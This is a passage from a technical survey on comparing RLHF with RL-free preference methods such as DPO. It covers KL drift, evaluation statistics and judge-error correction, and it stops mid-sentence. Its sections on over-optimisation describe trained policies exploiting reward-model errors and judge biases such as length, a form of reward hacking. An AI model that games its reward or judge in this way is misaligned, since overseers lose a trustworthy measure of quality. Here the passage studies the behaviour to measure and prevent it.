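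| Estimator | Estimate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Average log-ratio | 6.76 | 0.16 |
| Full next-token distributions | 6.76 | 0.11 |
| Log-ratio plus $\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta - 1$ | 6.28 | 2.54 |

Many RLHF libraries use the last estimator because it is never negative. It is unreliable here because a single answer that is $e^8$ times as likely under the reference model as under the trained model adds almost 3,000 to the sum. KL values from different libraries' training logs may therefore not be comparable. It is safer to recompute the KL for both methods with the same code.

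Longer answers also accumulate more drift because they have more tokens. At a KL of 0.05 per token, a 100-token answer has a total KL of 5 and a 200-token answer has 10. Reporting KL per token as well as the total shows whether one method's higher KL comes from a larger change in the model or only from longer answers.

### Plotting quality against drift

A single KL value for each method is of little use, because how far each method drifts depends on its settings. A better approach is to train each method with several values of $\beta$, save checkpoints at regular intervals, and plot every checkpoint with its KL on the horizontal axis and its win rate under an independent judge on the vertical axis. The upper edge of each method's points is its frontier, the highest win rate it reached at each level of drift.

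Suppose DPO's best win rates are 58%, 63% and 60% at KLs of 4, 10 and 25, and PPO's are 55%, 62% and 67%. DPO is ahead at low drift, but PPO's best model has a higher win rate than DPO's. A team might choose DPO if it wants to preserve the SFT model's other skills, but would choose PPO if it cares only about this task.

However, KL does not measure how hard a method has optimised. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that PPO used far more KL than best-of-N for a similar gain. Best-of-N reached a KL of only about 10 with 60,000 samples per prompt. At equal scores from the training reward model, though, PPO eventually reached higher true quality. Some changes to a model add KL without affecting quality, so a method that needs more KL to reach the same quality isn't necessarily worse. It is more useful to compare the highest quality each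 method reaches.

### The sentiment experiment

The best-known plot of this kind comes from the DPO paper. Rafailov and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large to continue film reviews in a positive tone. After SFT, they sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 review openings and used a sentiment classifier to label all six pairs from each opening, which gave 150,000 preference pairs. The same classifier defined the true reward, so they could measure quality exactly.

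The experiment had 22 training runs. PPO used target KLs of 3, 6, 9 and 12, and DPO used $\beta$ values of 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 5. The other runs used simpler methods, such as SFT on the chosen continuations. Each model's average reward and sequence-level KL were measured every 100 steps. DPO had the highest reward at every level of KL, ahead of both PPO with a learned reward model and PPO with direct access to the true reward.

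This second win shows that a weak reward model cannot be the whole explanation, because that version of PPO was trained on the true reward. PPO must have stopped short of the optimum, since the exact solution to the RLHF objective has the highest reward possible at its level of KL and DPO could not have beaten it. The experiment is good evidence that DPO was easier to optimise than the PPO implementations of 2023.

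Changes to the reinforcement learning method can move its frontier considerably. On a similar film-review task, Amini and colleagues used a relative of REINFORCE to train 18 models with the ordinary KL estimate in the penalty and 18 with their less noisy estimate. Models trained with the less noisy estimate made up 76% of the points on the combined frontier, and 95% of those with a KL below 5.

DPO's clear win doesn't carry over to dialogue, summarisation or translation, mainly because nobody knows the true reward for those tasks. The vertical axis has to show a judge's win rate instead, and a model can raise its win rate by exploiting the judge's biases. The experiment also suited DPO unusually well, because the preference pairs came from the same SFT model that DPO then trained, and the labels contained no errors. In the grid of training arms, this is self-sampled DPO with a perfect labeller.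 In real summarisation data, raters disagree with one another and often compare summaries written by other models.

### Over-optimisation with a reward model

In RLHF, a reward model's errors make its scores exaggerate the improvement in quality, but random errors alone do not explain why quality eventually falls. In the best-of-16 example from the discussion of judges, error accounted for half of the gain in score, but quality still rose. Gao and colleagues prove that with independent, normally distributed errors, expected quality keeps rising with the score. For quality to fall, something else must happen, such as the reward model becoming less accurate as the policy changes.

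Tang and colleagues observed such a decline. The smaller preference model that supplied their training signal matched the 11-billion-parameter model's judgements less and less often as online training moved the policy away from the original data, so the policy was optimising a less reliable signal. A reward model can also learn a shortcut, such as "longer is better", that works on the training pairs but fails when a policy takes it to extremes.

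To measure the effect, Gao and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human raters. It labelled 100,000 pairs, on which they trained smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then ran PPO against the smaller models and tracked the large model's score. With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, the true reward followed

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to each reward model. The curve peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$. With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.4$, for example, the reward is 1.45 at a KL of 4, peaks at 1.79 at a KL of 20, and falls to 0.79 at a KL of 100.

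Larger reward models and more preference data raised the true reward that PPO could reach. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were barely better than chance. Adding a KL penalty did not raise the true reward reached at a given KL divergence from the starting policy, and had much the same effect as stopping early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

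### Over-optimisation without a reward model

Over-optimisation persists without a separate reward model. For *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on Reddit summaries with DPO, IPO and SLiC. They used seven values of $\beta$ for each method and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

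Win rates rose and then fell as KL grew for all three losses. Most of the loosely constrained 6.9-billion-parameter runs peaked after only a quarter of the first epoch. The smallest model over-optimised almost immediately, as some PPO summarisers of that size did in Huang and colleagues' experiments. IPO's win rates fell least, and at the largest size they fell little or not at all. Penalising length changed the curve but did not prevent the decline, so the models were exploiting more than a preference for long summaries.

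Gao and colleagues' formula also fitted these win rates well, but a simple quadratic in $d$ fitted them about equally well. The formula's good fit therefore does not show that the two kinds of method fail for the same reason.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues trace the decline to how little the preference data constrains the model. Suppose there are three possible answers, and the data contains one vote for $y_1$ over $y_2$ and one for $y_2$ over $y_1$.

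| Probability of | $y_1$ | $y_2$ | $y_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Another DPO solution | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.98 |

Both rows minimise the DPO loss, because the votes are evenly split and the loss is therefore lowest when the probabilities of $y_1$ and $y_2$ change by the same factor. As in the earlier three-action example, the DPO loss does not depend on how much probability $y_3$ gets, whereas the KL penalty in RLHF would measure a drift of 2.2 for the second row.

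The researchers also trained a small network on a single preference between two sequences. All three losses moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data.

A later study, *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025), blames where offline methods apply their regularisation. Writing $g$ for the gap between the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected answers, the DPO loss near the start of training is approximately

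$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} \approx \log 2 - \frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathbb{E}[g] + \frac{\beta^2}{8}\,\mathbb{E}[g^2]$$

The second term widens the gap and the third restrains it, but both averages cover only the answers in the dataset. As the model drifts, its answers become less like them, so the third term restrains the gap on text the model no longer generates. The proposed remedy, importance sampling, reweights the dataset's answers to compensate for this difference.

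On this account, offline methods should decline more sharply than online ones, and the study presents Tang and colleagues' curves as evidence of this. The comparison is not entirely fair, because some of the offline runs lasted 20,000 steps and the online runs 4,000, so those offline runs had more time to deteriorate. Both kinds of method declined, and online training reached higher peaks.

Zhang (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, suggests training offline but keeping an explicit preference model, which supplies a probability for each pair in place of a yes-or-no label. If the model gives the chosen answer a 70% chance of winning, the DPO loss is lowest at a gap of $\log(0.7/0.3)/\beta$, or about 8.5 with $\beta = 0.1$. With a yes-or-no label, the loss keeps falling as the gap widens. Zhang concludes from controlled experiments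 that the explicit preference model is a key reason why DPO in rounds beats offline DPO. Swamy and colleagues' results pointed to the new answers instead, so the question remains open.

Over-optimisation is easier to spot in RLHF, where the training reward keeps rising while an independent judge's win rate falls. DPO has no equally useful warning sign, because within each model size, neither the training loss nor the accuracy of the implicit reward was clearly related to the win rate. A team using DPO therefore has to generate and judge answers from checkpoints at, say, 10%, 25%, 50% and 100% of the first epoch. Results for both methods should include the win rates of the best and last checkpoints.

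### Diversity

The usual test of diversity samples 16 answers to each prompt at temperature 1 and measures how much they differ. Three metrics are common:

- **Distinct n-grams** counts different word sequences and corrects for length, since longer texts repeat more.
- **Sentence-BERT diversity** turns each answer into a vector that represents its meaning, and subtracts the average similarity between pairs of vectors from 1.
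- **NLI diversity** uses a model trained on natural language inference to check whether answers imply or contradict one another.

None of these metrics measures the quality of the answers, and random text would score very well on the first. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, therefore count only answers that are usable and different from one another. If a model writes ten different programs but only three run, it scores 0.3. If eight of another model's ten programs run, with five different behaviours among them, it scores 0.5.

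They applied this idea to 108 open-ended programming tasks and, with a model judge, to 100 creative writing prompts. Preference-tuned models often looked less diverse than SFT models on metrics that ignored quality, especially after reinforcement learning, but were more diverse when the metrics took quality into account. Their usable programs resembled one another more, but they produced enough additional usable programs to outweigh this. The study compared publicly released models, many of which differ in training data as well as method, so it is better evidence about preference training in general than about how DPO compares with PPO.

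Low diversity may be harmless in summarisation, where a user wants one good summary, but it matters more for a chat assistant that helps users come up with ideas.

### From Reddit posts to news

*An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) measured how well preference training on Reddit posts transfers to CNN/DailyMail articles. GPT-5-nano compared each summary from Llama-3.1-8B with a human reference. The generalisation gap is the win rate on Reddit posts minus the win rate on CNN/DailyMail articles.

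| Trained on Reddit data only | Reddit | News | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, no training | 45.0% | 16.0% | 29.0 |
| SFT | 59.6% | 36.1% | 23.5 |
| KTO | 81.1% | 51.1% | 30.0 |
| ORPO | 61.0% | 35.3% | 25.7 |
| GRPO | 62.6% | 58.8% | 3.8 |

The base model also has a gap of 29 points, so the gap cannot be attributed to preference training. The news references are harder to beat. KTO's gap is about as large, yet it summarises news far better than the base model. A small gap can also result from a poor score on the familiar task, so a comparison needs both scores. GRPO does best of these models on news, but KTO beats it by 18 points on Reddit posts.

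The choice of training data mattered more than the method. Karouzos and colleagues had a larger model write summaries of news articles and used these as the preferred answers. SFT on them alone raised Llama's win rate on news to 83.4%, the highest in the study, but training on this synthetic data also made the summaries much more alike. A little data from the new domain may close the gap, which is worth checking before crediting a method with good transfer.

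### Five measures from one pipeline

In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023), Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues introduced a design that tests generalisation and diversity together. They found that RLHF with PPO generalised better than SFT but produced less varied answers. Janiak and colleagues extended the design to DPO, KTO and ORPO, and added measures of safety, conciseness and proactivity.

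All four methods trained the same SFT version of LLaMA-7B for five epochs on a mix of general instructions and safety data. The familiar test prompts were general instructions from AlpacaFarm. The unfamiliar ones came from Reddit TL;DR and from AlpacaEval, which has harder instructions with several steps. Only about 0.7% of the training prompts asked for a summary, so TL;DR was a largely new task. BeaverTails and DataAdvisor tested how the models responded to harmful requests.

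In most rows below, the score is the share of answers that the judge, Llama 3.1 70B, rated at least as good as a reference answer. Proactivity means offering guidance or a safe alternative when refusing. Safety is the average of the rates of harmless answers, harmful requests refused and harmless requests answered. A separate classifier checked the factuality of the TL;DR summaries. All figures are for temperature 1.

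| Score (%) | SFT | PPO | DPO | KTO | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality, familiar prompts | 74.0 | 77.6 | 76.5 | 79.7 | 77.6 |
| Factuality, AlpacaEval | 60.5 | 58.9 | 66.2 | 66.9 | 62.1 |
| Factuality, several steps | 75.8 | 75.4 | 85.0 | 85.8 | 81.1 |
| Factuality, TL;DR | 80.7 | 80.5 | 81.2 | 80.5 | 80.9 |
| Safety, BeaverTails | 60.2 | 86.2 | 91.7 | 80.3 | 71.2 |
| Safety, DataAdvisor | 38.8 | 98.4 | 98.0 | 77.3 | 69.4 |
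| Conciseness, AlpacaEval | 48.7 | 56.1 | 25.6 | 31.9 | 44.1 |
| Conciseness, TL;DR | 52.9 | 53.7 | 53.4 | 52.9 | 53.3 |
| Proactivity, BeaverTails | 9.9 | 46.1 | 63.2 | 36.8 | 22.7 |
| Proactivity, DataAdvisor | 0.5 | 32.8 | 74.7 | 23.5 | 19.2 |
| Sentence-BERT diversity, AlpacaEval | 28.8 | 30.2 | 26.1 | 19.5 | 30.8 |
| Sentence-BERT diversity, TL;DR | 37.0 | 34.0 | 36.2 | 34.6 | 37.5 |

DPO and KTO held up best on factuality, leading PPO by 7 to 10 points on the two unfamiliar instruction sets. On familiar prompts, the four methods were within about 3 points of one another, so a test without new inputs would not have shown most of this difference.

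PPO and DPO were the safest. The safety score overstates how safe the others are, because a model that complied with every harmful request could still earn about a third of the marks by answering harmless ones. On DataAdvisor, PPO and DPO gave harmful answers to about 2% of requests, KTO to 34%, ORPO to 46% and SFT to 91%.

PPO offered the best balance between conciseness and proactivity. DPO was the most proactive, but its answers were much longer, and a long refusal has more room for advice. The conciseness scores are the least reliable, because the judge agreed with experts least often on this measure. Three experts judged each of four models' answers to 160 prompts, giving 1,920 judgements, but those models did not include PPO, DPO, KTO or ORPO.

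On TL;DR, the four methods were almost identical in factuality and conciseness, and SFT did just as well, so preference training on other tasks evidently did little for summarisation here. Best-of-16 with PPO's reward model raised factuality to 88.3% but lowered conciseness to 12.0%, probably because the reward model scored long summaries higher.

The paper's combined diversity scores are best avoided. Janiak and colleagues describe them as an average of three metrics, but the published totals match the average of only two. At temperature 1, the TL;DR totals instead equal one minus that average, which reverses the ranking and makes PPO appear to be the most diverse method, although its component scores place it last. The Sentence-BERT scores above avoid both problems and show a clear loss of diversity for KTO on AlpacaEval, with smaller differences elsewhere.

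The methods shared a pipeline but may not have drifted equally far. Janiak and colleagues tuned PPO's penalty to keep its KL below 6, because false refusals rose steeply above that, but the other methods had no such limit. DPO's long answers might reflect greater drift, and plotting each measure against KL would show whether they do.

The safety ranking also changed with the base model. On BeaverTails, the DPO version of LLaMA-7B gave harmful answers to 11% of requests and the KTO version to 29%. When Janiak and colleagues trained Qwen2 with these methods, the DPO version gave harmful answers to 42% and the KTO version to 17%.

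## Deciding whether a method matches or beats another

Suppose raters prefer DPO's answer to PPO's on 46 of 100 prompts. The 95% confidence interval for DPO's win rate runs from about 36% to 56%. It includes 50%, so the difference is not significant, and a paper might report that DPO matches PPO. But the same data are compatible with PPO winning 64% of the time. A test on 20 prompts would be even more likely to produce a "match", because small tests rarely find significant differences.

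Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, examined a real comparison of two ways of training an image model. With two runs each, the methods had scored within 0.006 of each other, and the margin for calling them equal was 0.01. A proper equivalence test with so few runs had about a 3% chance of success. Raising that chance to 80% would have taken 12 runs of each method, even if the methods had been identical.

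Claims that one method matches another are often made without a margin, meaning the largest difference that would still count as equal. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, audited 16 claims that a compressed model performs as well as its original, and none of the sources had stated a margin in advance.

### Better, no worse and equivalent

Let $W$ be DPO's win rate against PPO, and let $\delta$ be the non-inferiority margin, the largest shortfall that still counts as matching. A team can then make three different claims:

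- DPO is better if $W$ is above 50%.
- DPO is no worse, or non-inferior, if $W$ is above $50\% - \delta$.
- The methods are equivalent if $W$ lies between $50\% - \delta$ and $50\% + \delta$.

A team that wants to drop reinforcement learning usually needs to show only that the RL-free method is not meaningfully worse than RLHF, since it won't mind if the method turns out better. A researcher who argues that the choice of method makes little difference should test for equivalence, which also requires that the RL-free method is not meaningfully better.

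By convention, "better" requires the whole 95% interval to lie above 50%. For "no worse", the lower end of the 90% interval must lie above $50\% - \delta$. For equivalence, the whole 90% interval must fit inside the margin. Statisticians call this last procedure two one-sided tests (TOST), because each end of the interval acts as a separate test with a 5% error rate. With a margin of 3 points, the results look like this:

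| 90% interval for DPO's win rate | Better | No worse | Equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% to 58% | Yes | Yes | No |
| 50.8% to 52.8% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 48% to 52% | No | Yes | Yes |
| 48% to 56% | No | Yes | No |
| 47.4% to 49.4% | No, PPO is better | Yes | Yes |
| 44% to 56% | No | No | No |

A method can be significantly worse and still equivalent, as in the fifth row, if the difference is real but too small to matter. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) has a similar result for a small model trained with reinforcement learning. The 90% interval for the difference between its ratings and GPT-4o mini's was 0.002 to 0.229 points on a five-point scale, which excludes zero but is within the stated margin of 0.25. The two would not have been equivalent with a margin of 0.2.

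### Choosing a margin

The margin can decide the result, so researchers have to choose it before they see the data. *Does Summary Evaluation Survive Translation to Other Languages?* (2021) found that the number of successful equivalence tests depended heavily on the margin, and its researchers had no strong reason to prefer one value. Reporting the result at a stricter and a looser margin helps readers who disagree with the choice. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) used 5 points as its main margin and repeated the tests at 3 and 7.

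For a win rate, a sensible margin depends on how much RLHF improves on the SFT model. If PPO barely beats SFT, a method could fall within a few points of PPO by doing nothing at all. The Bradley-Terry model gives the win rate against SFT that DPO would have at the edge of the margin:

| PPO against SFT | DPO against SFT, 3-point margin | DPO against SFT, 5-point margin |
|---|---|---|
| 53% | 50% | 48% |
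| 60% | 57% | 55% |
| 70% | 67% | 66% |

If PPO wins 60% of comparisons against SFT, a 5-point margin lets DPO count as matching PPO even if it loses half of PPO's 10-point gain over an even split, which is about as much as most teams would accept. If PPO wins only 53%, the same margin makes no sense because it is larger than the whole gain. A comparison should therefore confirm that RLHF clearly beats SFT before it tests whether another method matches RLHF.

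For a translation metric, the margin should reflect the size of difference that people notice. *Navigating the Metrics Maze* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) estimated this from human ratings of 6,530 pairs of systems, and its results include the 80% thresholds quoted in the section on translation.

| Chance that people agree with the metric about which system is better | XCOMET gap | CometKiwi gap (2022 version) |
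|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| 70% | 0.76 | 0.33 |
| 80% | 1.24 | 0.53 |
| 90% | 1.99 | 0.85 |

The 80% gap is suitable for claiming improvement but too wide for claiming equivalence, because people would usually notice a difference that large. For equivalence, a margin near the 70% row, about 0.75 on XCOMET, is easier to defend, although these thresholds are averages over many languages.

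Published margins can be much wider. In *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation*, Kim, Zouhar and colleagues (2026) tested whether coherent documents score the same as documents stitched together from several systems' translations. They allowed a margin of 5 points on XCOMET (0.05 on its original scale) and 3 points on human ESA scores. M²PO scores only 2.5 XCOMET points above the untrained model it started from, so a 5-point margin could make preference training appear to make no difference. The ESA margin is more reasonable but still generous, since it exceeds the 2.8-point lead that Gemini 2.5 Pro had over GPT-4.1 in the same study's ratings of coherent documents.

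### How many prompts

If every comparison has a winner and the methods are close, a single verdict has a standard deviation of about 0.5. The number of prompts needed is then roughly

$$n = \frac{0.25\,(z_1 + z_2)^2}{d^2}$$

Here $d$ is the true difference from 50% for a claim of "better", or the margin for claims of "no worse" and "equivalent" if the methods are equal. The value of $z_1$ sets the error rate and $z_2$ sets the power, the chance that the test succeeds when the claim is true. For 80% power, $z_1 + z_2$ is $1.96 + 0.84$ for "better", $1.645 + 0.84$ for "no worse" and $1.645 + 1.28$ for "equivalent".

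| Claim | True win rate | Prompts for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| Better | 60% | 200 |
| Better | 55% | 780 |
| Better | 53% | 2,200 |
| No worse, 5-point margin | 50% | 620 |
| No worse, 3-point margin | 50% | 1,700 |
| Equivalent, 5-point margin | 50% | 860 |
| Equivalent, 3-point margin | 50% | 2,400 |
| Equivalent, 3-point margin | 49% | 3,900 |

The 200 prompts that Spangher and colleagues used are enough to detect a large difference between methods but far too few to show that they match. Halving the margin within which two methods count as matching quadruples the number of prompts needed. A true difference of even 1 point raises that number by more than half, because it takes up a third of the margin.

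An equivalence test needs the larger $z_2$ because the confidence interval can extend past the margin at either end. Singh's tables use 0.84 instead of 1.28, so their sample sizes give only about 60% power when the true difference is zero. Multiplying them by 1.39 raises the power to the intended 80%.

Ties make equivalence easier to show because they pull the win rate towards 50%. In Xu and colleagues' dialogue test, where 28% of verdicts were ties, PPO's win rate against offline DPO was 56% with ties counted as half a win, and 58% among the pairs with a winner. With that many ties, a 3-point margin allows a gap of 4.2 points among decided pairs. Some ties occur because the judge changes its verdict when the answers swap places, which shows a weakness in the judge more than equality between the answers. If a judge always picked the first answer, every comparison made in both orders would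 be a tie, and every pair of methods would appear equivalent.

Two control comparisons can help show whether a judge is reliable. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) compares two samples from the same model, where the true difference is zero. It adapts an earlier method from Kaplan (2026), which also included cases with a known difference. For preference training, the known-difference control can compare the RLHF model with the SFT model. If the judge can't distinguish those two, its failure to distinguish DPO from PPO is little evidence that the methods perform equally well.

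Some evaluations score each model separately, as translation metrics do. The analysis should then use the difference between the two scores on each prompt. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, shows why this pairing helps:

$$\mathrm{Var}(A - B) = \mathrm{Var}(A) + \mathrm{Var}(B) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A, B)$$

If both models find the same prompts hard, the covariance is positive and the noise shrinks. With equal variances and a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance. (Miller's worked example puts the saving at a third, but the formula gives half.)

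Related test items increase the standard error. Sentences from one document tend to be easy or hard together, so 100 sentences from 10 documents give less information than 100 from 100 documents. Miller found that accounting for this tripled the standard error on a reading test with several questions per passage. Messing (2026), as summarised in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, found that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. If the true standard error is twice the reported one, a nominal 90% interval contains the true value only about 59% of the time.

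### Adding variation between training runs

Testing one pair of trained models on many prompts gives a precise comparison of that pair, but a claim about the methods also has to cover models trained with other seeds. Suppose DPO wins 49.5% of 2,400 comparisons with PPO. The standard error from the prompts is 1.02 points, so the 90% interval runs from 47.8% to 51.2%. That interval lies within 3 points of 50%, so these two models are equivalent by that margin.

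Now suppose the 2,400 comparisons were spread over three seeds per method, and that changing either method's seed moves the win rate with a standard deviation of 2 points. The two sources of variance add up:

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{1.02^2 + \frac{2^2}{3} + \frac{2^2}{3}} = 1.93$$

The interval widens to 46.3% to 52.7%, so it doesn't show equivalence. More prompts alone cannot fix this, because even with unlimited prompts the standard error would be 1.63 points and the interval would reach down to 46.8%. An 80% chance of showing equivalence within 3 points would take about ten seeds per method and 10,000 prompts. With a 5-point margin, about five or six seeds per method and 2,400 prompts would be enough.

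Even the wider interval is too narrow, because it treats the 2-point spread as known. When a team estimates the spread from three runs per method, the multiplier should come from the t distribution, which gives about 2.13 instead of 1.645. The interval then runs from 45.4% to 53.6%.

A few seeds also give a poor estimate of the spread. In Li's study, the standard deviation of DPO's maths score at 1.5 billion parameters was 0.6 points in one set of three seeds and 2.3 points in another with five. The true spread could plausibly be three times the observed one after three runs, and about twice after five. Knopov and Shvai therefore recommend planning with a cautious upper estimate. For their own image models, with only two runs each, the plausible number of runs needed ranged from 4 to 3,542. They don't rely on their planning formula for fewer than five runs per method.

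The seeds should cover every part of the method, so each RLHF seed should train a new reward model as well as a new policy. Otherwise, a reward model that turns out well by chance would help every PPO run.

### Bootstrapping over prompts and seeds

A bootstrap can combine both kinds of variation without a formula. It repeatedly builds a new dataset by drawing from the existing one with replacement:

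1. Draw five DPO runs from the five available, so that some appear twice and others not at all. Do the same for PPO.
2. Draw the same number of prompts as in the test set, and use the same draw for both methods. For translation, draw whole documents.
3. Compute DPO's win rate over the drawn runs and prompts.
4. Repeat several thousand times and take the 5th and 95th percentiles as the 90% interval.

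Bootstrap intervals are usually computed by resampling only the prompts, which can make them very unreliable. In the simulations by Knopov and Shvai where seeds mattered most, 95% intervals computed this way contained the true difference only about 53% of the time, regardless of the number of runs. Resampling the runs as well raised this to 84% with two runs and to 94–95% with five to eight. The bootstrap still underestimates the variance between runs when there are few of them, by a third with three runs. For the final decision, it is safer to use the t interval and keep the bootstrap as a check.

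### Correcting for judge errors

If a judge is right 70% of the time and its errors are random, as in the earlier calculation for Spangher and colleagues' judge, a true win rate $p$ produces an observed win rate of $0.3 + 0.4p$. An observed rate of 62% therefore implies a true rate of 80%. Recovering $p$ requires dividing by 0.4, which makes the standard error 2.5 times as large. On 2,400 prompts, it rises from 1.0 to 2.6 percentage points.

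Without the correction, an evaluator is more likely to conclude wrongly that two methods match. A true win rate of 57.5% would appear as 53% with this judge, so a 3-point margin on its verdicts allows a true win rate 7.5 points away from 50%.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the general correction. Let $q_1$ be the chance that the judge picks DPO when people prefer DPO, and $q_0$ the chance that it picks PPO when people prefer PPO. If $\hat{p}$ is the observed win rate, the corrected one is

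$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{\hat{p} + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

A team has to estimate $q_0$ and $q_1$ from pairs that people have also judged, which adds error. Suppose people judge 500 pairs and prefer each method in half of them, and both rates come out at 70%. If the observed win rate is 50% on 2,400 prompts, the corrected win rate has a standard error of 5.7 points. The 500 human verdicts alone would give a standard error of 2.2 points. When the two rates are equal, the correction gives a smaller standard error than the human verdicts alone only if the judge is right at least 85% of the time. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena votes, and none reached that accuracy, although the best came close.

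Another method, called PPI++, starts from the human verdicts and uses the model judge only to adjust them:

$$\hat{\theta} = \bar{h} + \lambda\,(\hat{p}_{\text{all}} - \hat{p}_{\text{labelled}})$$

The first term is the win rate in the human-labelled sample. The bracketed term is the judge's win rate on a large set of unlabelled prompts minus its win rate on the labelled ones. The weight $\lambda$ is close to zero for a poor judge, so the estimate then relies almost entirely on the human verdicts. In the example above, this method would lower the standard error from 2.2 to 2.1 points with a 70% judge, and to about 1.7 with an 85% judge. For close comparisons, model verdicts can make a human study more precise but can't replace it.

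### When the errors depend on the method

The simple 70% correction assumes that the judge makes the same errors whichever method wrote the better answer. Length bias breaks this assumption. Suppose DPO writes longer answers and the judge likes length. It picks DPO on 80% of the pairs where people prefer DPO, but picks PPO on only 60% of the pairs where people prefer PPO. It is still right 70% of the time on average. If the methods are really equal, DPO's observed win rate is

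$$0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.4 = 60\%$$

A correction that assumes 70% in both directions turns the measured 60% into 75%, which makes the error worse. Using the separate rates gives $(0.6 + 0.6 - 1)/0.4 = 50\%$, which is correct. The rates must also come from the models under comparison, because rates from two models with equally long answers would not reflect errors caused by a difference in length.

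*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports failures like this on real data. The judge, Mistral Large, marked Gemma 3's and Qwen 2.5's answers to exam questions as right or wrong, and Fiedler compared its marks with the answer key. The table shows Gemma 3's lead over Qwen 2.5, in points.

| | Maths | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Judge's marks, uncorrected | −4.6 | −12.7 |
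| Corrected with one set of error rates for both models | −8.9 | −33.0 |
| PPI++, with separate human labels for each model | −0.9 | +14.9 |

The judge was much worse at marking Gemma's biology answers than Qwen's, and the shared correction magnified the problem. The two models were practically equal in maths, but both the raw marks and the shared correction showed a significant lead for Qwen. PPI++ did best, although it overstated the biology gap and its interval did not contain the true value.

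To check the assumption, a team can group the pairs by which method people preferred and compute the judge's accuracy in each group, then do the same with the pairs grouped by which method wrote the longer answer. If accuracy clearly differs between groups, the team should use the human verdicts to decide the result.

### Many comparisons

If a team tests ten methods against PPO with a 5% error rate per test, and none is really better, it has up to a 40% chance of at least one false win. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the error rate by the number of tests, removes this problem but is stricter than necessary. Li used it for the 20 versions of DPO.

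Holm's method gives the same protection as the Bonferroni correction and misses fewer real differences. It sorts the p-values from $k$ comparisons and compares the smallest with $0.05/k$, the next with $0.05/(k-1)$ and so on, stopping at the first that exceeds its threshold. With p-values of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04, only the first is significant under Bonferroni, which uses a threshold of 0.0167 for all three. Holm's thresholds are 0.0167, 0.025 and 0.05, so all three are significant. *evalci* (2026), a Python library, applies Holm's method to every pair of models in an evaluation, including pairs that a researcher might prefer not to report.

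Claiming that DPO matches RLHF on at least one of three tasks requires a correction for multiple comparisons, because each task is another chance of a false success. Claiming that it matches RLHF on all three requires no correction, because every test has to succeed, but this also makes the claim harder to establish. With 80% power on each task, all three tests succeed only about half the time, even if DPO is as good as RLHF on all three tasks.

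### A complete plan

The following plan tests whether RL-free training is no worse than RLHF on all three tasks. Within each task, every arm starts from the same SFT model and is tuned until its validation curve flattens.

| | Dialogue | Summarisation | Machine translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL-free arms | Offline DPO, online DPO | Offline DPO, online DPO | CPO on the starting model's translations, online DPO |
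| RLHF arm | PPO or GRPO, whichever does better on validation prompts | PPO or GRPO, chosen the same way | GRPO |
| Training signal | One set of human pairs | One set of human pairs | CometKiwi |
| Final seeds per arm | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Test material | 3,900 new user prompts | 3,900 held-out Reddit posts | 600 segments from recent WMT documents, per direction |
| Human evaluation | 1,500 prompts per comparison | 1,500 posts per comparison | ESA scores on every segment |
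| Model evaluation | The other 2,400 prompts, with a judge from an unrelated family | The other 2,400 posts, with the same kind of judge | MetricX for checkpoints, an unrelated language model as a check |
| Margin | 5 points of win rate | 5 points of win rate | 3 ESA points |
| Must not get worse | Safe answers, needless refusals, exact instructions | Unsupported claims, coverage | Major errors |

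The final stage takes 45 training runs. The judge also gives verdicts on the human-evaluated prompts, so that PPI++ can combine the two sets of verdicts. At two minutes per human verdict, 1,500 prompts take 50 hours, so running both comparisons on both dialogue and summarisation takes 200 hours. Scoring 600 segments from three arms takes about 45 hours per translation direction at WMT25's pace for Japanese.

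If the seed spread is again 2 points and the judge is right 70% of the time, the 90% interval for a win rate extends about 3.3 points on either side of the estimate, so a method passes if its estimated win rate is at least 48.3%. A method that is equal to RLHF has slightly more than an 80% chance of passing.

The translation figures are rougher. Kim and colleagues' reported intervals imply a standard deviation of about 12 ESA points for paired score differences. If seeds add a spread of 1 point, showing that two methods are equivalent within 3 points takes a little over 300 independent segments, and using 600 allows for similarity between segments from the same document. Showing even that a method is no more than 2 points worse would take more than 1,100 independent segments.

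The team should write down these rules before the final runs:

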